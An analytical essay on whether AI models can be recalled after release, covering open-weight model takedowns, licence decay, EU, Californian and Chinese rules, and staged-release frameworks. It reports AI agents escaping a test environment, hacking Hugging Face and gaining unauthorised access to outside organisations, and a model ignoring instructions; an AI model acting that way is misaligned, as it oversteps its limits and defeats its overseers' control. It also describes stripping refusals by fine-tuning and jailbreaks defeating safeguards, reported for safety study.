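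In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined what remained in circulation the following winter. They collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people request fake sexual images, and found links to 1,451 models that their makers described as sexually explicit. Nearly all the links led to one archive of models that other platforms had removed. Of the models in that archive, 63% had at some point disappeared from their original platform but could still be downloaded. This figure doesn't measure the share of deleted models that survive, because an archive contains only the survivors. But it shows that deletion had not kept those models from the people most likely to misuse them.

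Technical progress has also made the banned files less necessary. Cui and colleagues found that newer tools can undress or animate a person from a single photograph, without a LoRA for that person. Of the fake images and videos on the board, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. A ban on models of particular people does not protect a victim whose abuser needs only a base model and a picture from social media.

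Hosting platforms still remove models selectively. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "heretic", and many were still there. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words associated with abusive image models and got more than 29,000 results, although a word in a model's name doesn't prove what people use the model for. Unless a statute requires more, each platform decides how thoroughly to search for models to remove.

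### Why blocking DeepSeek's app was not a recall

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, offers a chatbot app and publishes the weights of its models. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked the app, and in February South Korea suspended new downloads of it until April. Both were concerned about how the company handled users' personal data.

The weights of R1, the model that had made the app famous, stayed on Hugging Face throughout. An Italian company could download them and run the model on its own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek. The block therefore addressed the privacy complaint even though the model remained available. It would have been a poor response to a complaint that R1 helped people write malware, for example, because a malware writer could use the weights without the app.

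To block the weights, a government would have to block every site that carries them and every derivative released under another name. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models as "unavoidable" in global competition, so a country that excluded them would also disrupt many legitimate products.

### Do licence terms follow the weights?

A licence can forbid uses such as surveillance or fraud, and can in principle extend the ban to derivatives, but most developers of popular models don't attempt this. *Current Model Cards* found that about 21% of the models it examined had a policy restricting their use. Many of the others have ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without restricting what people use the model for. Those rights are irrevocable, so a developer that later discovers a danger can put new terms on its next model but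 can't impose them on people who already have the current one.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing restrictions remain visible as people modify and republish a model. They took a snapshot of 2.1 million model pages on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models came from which, mostly from their makers' descriptions. They then picked 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use and used a program to check the licences of 133,812 descendants for similar restrictions.

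The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved with every 1.31 steps away from the original. As a formula, after *h* steps the share is roughly

(1/2)^(*h*/1.31),

or about 20% after three steps and 7% after five. Suppose a developer forbids surveillance, a hobbyist fine-tunes the model, somebody else merges the result with another model, and a third person compresses it for use on a laptop. There is then about one chance in five that the page for the laptop version mentions any such restriction.

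Xu and colleagues also checked how often an outsider could tell from public records whether a restriction applied. For models seven steps down, this was possible 9% of the time. The usual problem was a missing licence rather than a contradictory one. The restriction may still be legally binding when nobody restates it, but a business that has never seen it is unlikely to comply.

Licence terms survive reuse better in ordinary software than in AI models. When Xu and colleagues followed a strict software licence through PyPI, a registry of packages for the Python programming language, its terms weakened over the first two steps and then roughly held steady. Packages list the other packages they depend on, so anyone can look up the licences. With a model, the maker of each new version has to restate the terms, and many don't.

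Hugging Face could make restrictions easier to trace by requiring a licence on every page. In a simulation, Xu and colleagues treated models without a stated or inheritable licence as restricted. If 75% of the pages with missing licences complied, outsiders could typically trace restrictions through about 20 steps instead of seven. A rule that only copied the parent model's licence had no effect until at least half the pages complied, because many families of models have no stated licence to copy.

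Licences that restrict how a model can be used are usually lost when the model is built into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written for AI models, which often prohibit particular uses, survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. The paper advises developers who need compliance to rely on contracts or controlled downloads, which they would have to arrange before the weights spread.

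A restrictive licence works best against people who publish under a name and want to avoid a lawsuit. According to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, which reposts a statement from Reddit, the Heretic Free Software Project removed all its derivatives of Meta's Llama models after receiving a legal notice. The project could clear only its own pages, so anyone who had already downloaded one of its models still had it.

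### Are takedowns useless?

There is substantial evidence that harmful activity moves elsewhere, but it comes mainly from image-sharing websites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake pornography, in May 2025. A company the site depended on had cut it off, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images. The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks. For each forum, they combined activity in its other pornography categories to forecast how much fake material people would have posted if neither event had happened. Actual activity ended up at or above the forecast on all three.

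Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure of MrDeepfakes shifted activity to other forums without reducing it. But on one forum the rise began before either event, so something else must have contributed. They also did not measure how much activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so the total could have fallen even as the other forums grew.

The effect of Civitai's ban is even harder to isolate. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief spike in the sharing of image-making tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, two months after the ban, and suggests that users had moved there from Civitai. But MrDeepfakes had closed in the same month as the ban, and its users were also looking for another site. Legal risk may matter to some makers of these tools, since one comment quoted in the paper describes a skilled producer of LoRAs who shares them only by torrent "because he is American".

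Most people on the board that Cui and colleagues studied could not make the fake images themselves, even though the models were free. They posted a photograph and waited for a more skilled user with the right hardware. Small obstacles therefore kept many people from using the models, but skilled users filled their requests. The most active of these users posted 780 of the 24,105 fake images and videos, an average of 19 a day. A takedown that deters many beginners but not users like this one may do little for the victims.

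A takedown is more effective when the model is very large, because few people have the hardware to run it. The image generators on the 4chan board need about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and the video generators 24, which an expensive home computer can provide. The largest language models need far more, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced attackers to misuse them. If the main cloud companies stopped offering such a model, a person with a copy of the weights and an ordinary laptop could not run it. But one company that keeps offering the model can easily undo the others' refusal, as OctoAI's decision to keep WizardLM-2 shows. Compression and cheaper chips will also let more people run today's largest models.

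Withdrawing a model harms legitimate users, who are the most likely to notice. They lose the official source of corrections and documentation, and if they use a re-uploaded copy, they must trust that a stranger hasn't altered it. The group that republished Stable Diffusion 1.5 listed one member and described its models as "legacy" and "deprecated". More than a year later, the files still had their original dates.

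The UK AI Security Institute still recommends halting downloads, because this can slow a model's spread. How much this helps depends on how many people already have the weights and whether anyone uses the delay. For example, if a new open-weight model turns out to be unusually good at breaking into a common kind of router, even an imperfect takedown could give the manufacturer a few more days to release a fix before most attackers have the model.

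## What does the law require of models already on the market?

Most of the takedowns so far were voluntary or followed bad publicity. Legislators have begun to require some corrections, even for models released before the rules existed. The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model withdrawn or recalled, and it requires providers to mark the output of systems they launched years ago. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

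### How the AI Act defines withdrawal and recall

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the finished product built around it, such as a chatbot app. Its definitions of withdrawal and recall, in Article 3, cover only systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines withdrawal as any measure "aiming to prevent" a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to a system that deployers have already received, and covers any measure that aims to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

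Both definitions depend on what a measure is meant to do, so a developer that asked every owner of a copy to delete it might have carried out a recall even if nobody complied. The term "deployers" also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition of recall doesn't cover a hobbyist with a copy on a home computer.

Article 20 contains the Act's clearest duty to repair an AI system that is already released. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell the businesses that distribute and use it. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it.

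| Already on the EU market | What the provider must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model first supplied before 2 August 2025 | Meet the Act's rules for such models | 2 August 2027 |
| General-purpose model first supplied since then | The same | Now; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video, first supplied before 2 August 2026 | Mark new output as AI-made | 2 December 2026 |
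| High-risk system for a use such as hiring | Meet the high-risk rules, generally only if its design changes significantly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The exemption for older high-risk systems is broad. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, explains that a provider that has lawfully supplied one unit before the rules start can keep supplying the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A company could launch a hiring tool in 2026 and still sell it to private employers in 2030 without coming under the duty to correct it. A significant redesign would make all the high-risk rules apply at once, which may discourage providers from adding any safeguard that needs one.

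### The Commission's power to have a model recalled

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk found in an official evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may first discuss the problem with the provider.

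The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over finished systems. The office now supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those embedded in very large online platforms, such as Grok inside X. It can have such a system withdrawn or recalled.

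The provider of a hosted model could comply with a recall by cutting off its European users. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its own page, ask hosting platforms to remove other copies and write to the customers it knows. The Act does not define the recall of a model, so it is unclear whether these steps would be enough.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When a journalist asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

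The AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office acted after an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, perhaps partly because it excludes testing done before a model reaches the market.

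### What older general-purpose models need by August 2027

Models supplied before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. ComplianceHub.Wiki notes that the Omnibus did not change this deadline. It applies to R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off.

Providers of general-purpose models must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. If a model is capable enough to count as a "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

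The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 limit what providers must do to older models. Providers need not retrain a model or make it unlearn anything if they cannot undo what they did, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such gap. This concession is sensible given the cost of retraining and the limits of unlearning, but it means that many older models will get better documentation and keep the same weights. The documentation may help a business that has downloaded a model decide whether to keep using it.

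### Marking the output of older systems in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise them as AI-made. The marks must be as effective and robust as technically feasible. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while those launched on or after that August date had to comply from launch.

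A provider that still offers an image generator from 2024 must now mark each new picture, usually by adding metadata and a watermark on its servers, or retire the generator, which may cost less if few people use it. Pictures made before August can stay unmarked. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the Commission recommends marking older content where technically feasible, which in practice excludes copies already in circulation.

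The Commission's guidelines, adopted on 20 July 2026, and its voluntary code of practice explain how to comply with Article 50. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, asked companies to combine metadata with a watermark because no single method was reliable enough. Companies that sign the code are not legally presumed to comply with Article 50, so they may still have to prove that their marks work.

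Open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act, but not from the marking duty in Article 50. If a company builds an image app on weights it downloaded in 2023 and offers the app in the EU under its own name, it is the provider and has to add the marks, even though the original developer never did. Someone who runs the same weights at home is not a provider, so the duty can apply to old weights only when a business uses them to offer a service.

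### California's rules for licences and hosting platforms

The California AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the state amended it again on 30 September. The final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), requires developers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio as far as is technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the developer, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and be extremely difficult to remove. Developers must also offer a free tool for checking content. Older systems get no extra grace period, except that assistive technology is exempt until 2029.

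The chairs of the group that worked on the European code describe the European and California rules as aligned in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*. However, California does not require marks in text, and it dropped an earlier requirement to offer users a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, the amendment's sponsor, argued that visible labels imply that all unlabeled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

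The amendment also softened the rules on licences. Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces the original law, which required a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had disabled the disclosure. The developer now has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the disclosure or stop using the system, including any copies, and to report back. If the licensee neither restores the disclosure nor stops using the system, the developer must tell the state's attorney general.

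The option to send a notice matters for open-weight models, because a developer can't revoke the rights it granted under a licence like Apache 2.0. But the rule applies only when the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has removed the disclosure, and it doesn't have to look for offenders. Most people who download a model are anonymous, so the duty will rarely arise.

The law may require more of hosting platforms. From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) forbids them to knowingly offer a generative AI system that does not place the required disclosures in its output. The ban covers free downloads and has no exception for older models. If a platform knows that an image generator from 2022 adds no disclosures, it would apparently have to stop offering it in California. Models that produce only text should be unaffected.

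The law is less clear about a model whose accompanying code adds a mark that users can delete. The penalties are also uncertain. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation for developers, but the law does not extend that daily rule to hosting platforms. Whatever the penalty, a platform that removes a model stops only downloads from its own site.

From the same date, large social networks, search engines and file-sharing sites must detect standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it out. These duties come from AB 2713, another September amendment, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces. They make existing marks more useful but don't add marks to the output of a model copy that doesn't mark what it generates.

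### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, about six months after the government published them. They apply to services already running as well as new ones. A service must put hidden labels in the metadata of the files it generates and, in many cases, add labels that people can see or hear. Social platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-made. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, check how they label it.

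The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools for doing so. The authorities could enforce this against a person who strips labels from a downloaded model's output, but they would first have to find that person, and an unlabelled file offers little help.

### Deletion orders and incident reports in the United States

US regulators have made companies delete models, but mainly because of how the companies obtained their data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo app had misled users about face recognition. The company had to delete the models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the diet company WW agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

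Algorithmic disgorgement is a remedy that requires a company to delete a model as well as the data used to build it. Deleting the whole model avoids the problem of unlearning, which is how to remove the data's influence from a model that stays in use. The remedy works when the company has the only copies. The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition on shoppers, also required the company to tell third parties to delete their material. The developer of an open-weight model could give that instruction only to the recipients it knew of.

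When the concern is a model's dangerous abilities rather than unlawful data, the federal government has used other powers, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. State laws focus on reporting. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit from 1 January 2027.

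Neither state's reporting duty requires the developer to withdraw the model. Reports could still help after an open-weight release, for instance by warning hospitals about a new kind of attack. But a developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and it has no logs from copies that others run privately.

### Can a recall duty work if nobody can carry out the recall?

If the Commission orders the recall of an open-weight model after 100,000 people have downloaded it, the developer can't disable any of the private copies. But because developers know about this power before they publish, the recall duty in effect applies at release, the last time they can prevent copies from spreading. A company that could face a fine over a failed recall has a reason to test its model more thoroughly, release it in stages or keep the weights on its own servers.

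According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. Tse and colleagues want the capability levels that trigger extra precautions to be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because fewer other controls remain if a safeguard fails.

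The main objection is that the threat of an impossible recall would deter developers from publishing weights, including weights that would do far more good than harm. Small developers have the most to fear because the maximum fine can be a much larger share of their annual turnover. It is 3% (€300 million) for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, but 75% (€15 million) for a laboratory with a turnover of €20 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a cautious lawyer would still warn the laboratory about the maximum.

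Developers can also withhold their models from Europe. Meta's licences for some of its Llama models that handle images exclude people and companies based in the EU, although its dispute with European regulators was largely about data protection. If more developers did the same, European researchers and businesses would lose lawful access, while criminals could still download the weights elsewhere.

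Legislators can answer much of this objection by requiring only what a developer can do, as the Omnibus does in one case. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers other systems if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must respond, but only as far as is reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the European Union specifically mentions open-source releases.

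Under this approach, the developer of an open-weight image generator would not have to retrieve every copy, but the model's safeguards are supposed to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". Deleting one line of code, which was enough to switch off Stable Diffusion's watermark, is presumably not a significant modification. Fine-tuning might be, in which case a developer could satisfy the rule with refusal training that other people will soon remove by fine-tuning the model.

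## What has to be settled before a model ships?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has almost no way to correct them. It therefore has to find out beforehand what other people could modify the model to do, and decide which findings would make it delay or cancel the release. The developer of a hosted model can put off more of this work, but not when a fault could do serious harm before anyone notices it.

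### Testing what other people could make of a model

Refusals can make a dangerous model look harmless in a test. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked it written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and gave the model extra practice in biology, it beat experts' score of about 20%. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it too, so the second result matters more in deciding whether to publish the weights.

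The test was part of the study by Wallace and colleagues of how much harm a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused, which did not noticeably reduce its general ability. Then they trained one version for biology, with access to the web, and another for hacking, on puzzles from security competitions.

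They compared both versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger. A model rated "High" in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

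The version trained on hacking barely improved and still performed worse than o3. On simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to link several steps, none of the models completed an exercise without hints. They often failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on hacking did little to fix these problems.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk from open-weight models, and published the weights. Its comparison with rival open-weight models probably overstated the added risk, because it had not retrained the rivals for harm and so underestimated their worst case. But it may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss, because the training material was limited, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

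Thinking Machines ran a similar check on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in 2026. Its tests covered weapons, hacking and everyday misuse, and included some harmful requests in images and audio and in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested the models, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on dangerous subjects. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

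Thinking Machines reports these results without scores, so outsiders can't judge how close the comparisons were. It describes training the models to comply, but doesn't mention the extra training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

That practice can matter a great deal, as Z.AI's models show. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking in June 2026. In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. It uses the same base model, and all its gains came from further training. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". A test in June that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have missed this potential. Few attackers could match Z.AI's training, but those with the money and skill to do so already had the weights.

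### Widening access step by step

In a staged release, the developer starts with the people most likely to use the model for defence and keeps control of the weights for as long as possible. Thinking Machines describes several steps:

1. Vetted security teams use the model through an API, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build their own protective tools.
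3. Vetted safety researchers study its internals under controlled conditions.
4. The public uses it through a monitored service, which shows the developer what people try to misuse it for.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

The order can vary, and the developer can stop at any point. Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than ordinary API access because customers can train the model to do harmful tasks, but the developer can still monitor them and cut them off. Hosted fine-tuning could give many customers most of what they want from open weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this step.

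Each step is supposed to produce evidence for or against taking the next one. If the developer sees many attempts to break into hospitals during monitored use, for example, it can stay at step 4 and warn the hospitals. Thinking Machines has not yet settled what evidence should be enough to move on, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without such criteria, a developer can end up moving through the steps on a fixed schedule, regardless of the evidence.

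### Z.AI's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay an open-weight release before. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI.

The company had reason for caution. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real, Z.AI reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, the Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations. But GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-writing tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247.

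During the delay, selected security partners examined the model in controlled settings, and Z.AI ran more safety tests. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. The company also offered to scan open-source software for flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel.

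Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. The review might influence a few very large cloud companies, but a smaller provider can run the model for anyone without a review.

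A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they had tested the safeguards for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and benefits from the comparison, and it tested Claude with protections that nobody can impose on a downloaded model. Still, simple techniques should not succeed so often against a model that had just had two weeks of extra safety work. Z.AI's model card gives detailed scores for coding and hacking, but none for how well the safeguards held.

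Irregular, a security research firm, also tested GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

### Could two weeks change anything that lasts?

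Most of the protections Z.AI described for GLM-5.3 either work only on its own servers or can be removed. Screening, monitoring and identity checks protect the hosted version. The refusals are part of the published model, but fine-tuning can remove them. Z.AI acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used that model. By 6 September, nine days after the release, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 37 compressed versions, which need less memory.

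Repairs to other software last longer. If GLM-5.3 helps somebody find a hole in the Linux kernel and the maintainers close it, the hole stays closed whichever model an attacker uses. But the maintainers have to write and test the repair, and then millions of computers have to install it, which often takes longer than two weeks. Defenders with access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models began in April, almost five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and according to Fasano and colleagues they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The two extra weeks probably mattered most to projects outside that group.

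The delay could also have had a lasting effect if Z.AI had been prepared to cancel the release, because a bad result on day ten would then have kept the weights off the internet. But the company announced an approximate release date before it had the results, which made cancelling more awkward. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.AI's temporary limits with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Registration can stay in place for as long as the danger lasts, though it also shuts out honest people who can't get approval.

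### Holding a model back

A developer can also withhold a model until it is satisfied, or never release it. OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, later released as gpt-oss, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back," as reported in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

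OpenAI has since held back hosted models too, even though it could have withdrawn them later. In August 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking skills and told the US government about the delay, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before releasing the model on 3 September. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) adds that businesses got access first so that they could fix their own weaknesses.

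OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled its planned October release over safety concerns, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It could have launched the model anyway and tried to correct it after release, as it did with GPT-4o. Earlier in September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, so launching with known problems would also have been embarrassing.

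Correcting a hosted model after release makes sense when harm builds up slowly enough for the developer to intervene, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. A model that can break into protected systems by itself could do irreversible damage within days, and rolling it back would not recover stolen data. Even waiting until launch day to add safeguards may be too late, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an evaluation.

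Cancelling one model doesn't stop other developers from reaching the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best hosted models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A developer that holds back a leading model can therefore give defenders some extra months, but that time does little good unless someone uses it to repair software.

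### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI turns these choices into three zones, based on the danger that remains after the developer has taken precautions.

| Zone | When a model belongs in it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards stripped out or with malicious fine-tuning. | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm. |
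| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further precautions. | Release in stages, approve each user, or offer an API while deciding about the weights. |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" in a field such as cyberattacks or biological threats. | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again. |

To choose a zone, Tse and colleagues consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. They recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, which allows for differences between fields. However, two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and the developer has an interest in the more lenient answer.

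The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Staged release restricts a yellow model only until the last stage, when anyone can download it. By the framework's definitions, the developer should publish the weights only if the model has become green by then, meaning its risk is acceptable even without safeguards. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release. Simple attacks on its safeguards have a high success rate, so the case for rating it green has to rest on what the model can do without safeguards, though the success rate doesn't prove that Z.AI chose the wrong zone.

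If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, nobody can reverse the release, so the framework calls for "ecosystem-level responses" that make society more resilient. Its examples include better cybersecurity, with AI that detects attacks, and compulsory checks of DNA orders. These checks work fully only if every DNA supplier does them, because a customer refused by one company could otherwise order from another.

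Thinking Machines treats patching software early and detecting attacks in progress as the first layer of defence against misuse of open-weight models. But patching only fixes known flaws on machines that someone updates, so an old router in a small clinic may stay vulnerable for years.

These defences can also change which models are safe to publish. A model that would be red today might become yellow or green once most companies have repaired the flaws it can find, so a developer that holds it back may still be able to release it openly later. The developer has to keep reassessing the model, though, because new software introduces new flaws and other people's fine-tuning methods improve.

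### The case for a lower danger threshold

Tse and colleagues would count an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because few controls remain after release. Everyone, from casual users to well-funded teams, also gets the weights at the same time, and the developer can't choose who has access.

Some invented numbers show how much lower the threshold might have to be. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a hosted model for a serious attack, its safeguards stop 950 of them, and each of the other 50 has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. If the developer publishes the weights and all 1,000 people get the model's help, the expected number rises to 10. To bring it back to 0.5, the developer would need a model that gave each attacker a 0.05% chance, a twentieth of the original.

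The argument also rests on the fact that a developer can't take the weights back after setting the threshold too high. If it sets the threshold too low, it can still publish the model a year later, though a year of benefits is lost. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that dangerous abilities increase more in larger models when someone removes their safeguards, so the stakes grow with the size of the model.

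Three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar point about hacking, warning that open-weight models nearly as skilled as the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells hosted models that compete with Z.AI's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that his warning came only weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

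### The case for counting only added risk

The opposing view is that a developer should consider a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it enables beyond what people can already do. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives researchers, hospitals and small companies of a better tool. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, and Thinking Machines relied mainly on it in its decision about Inkling.

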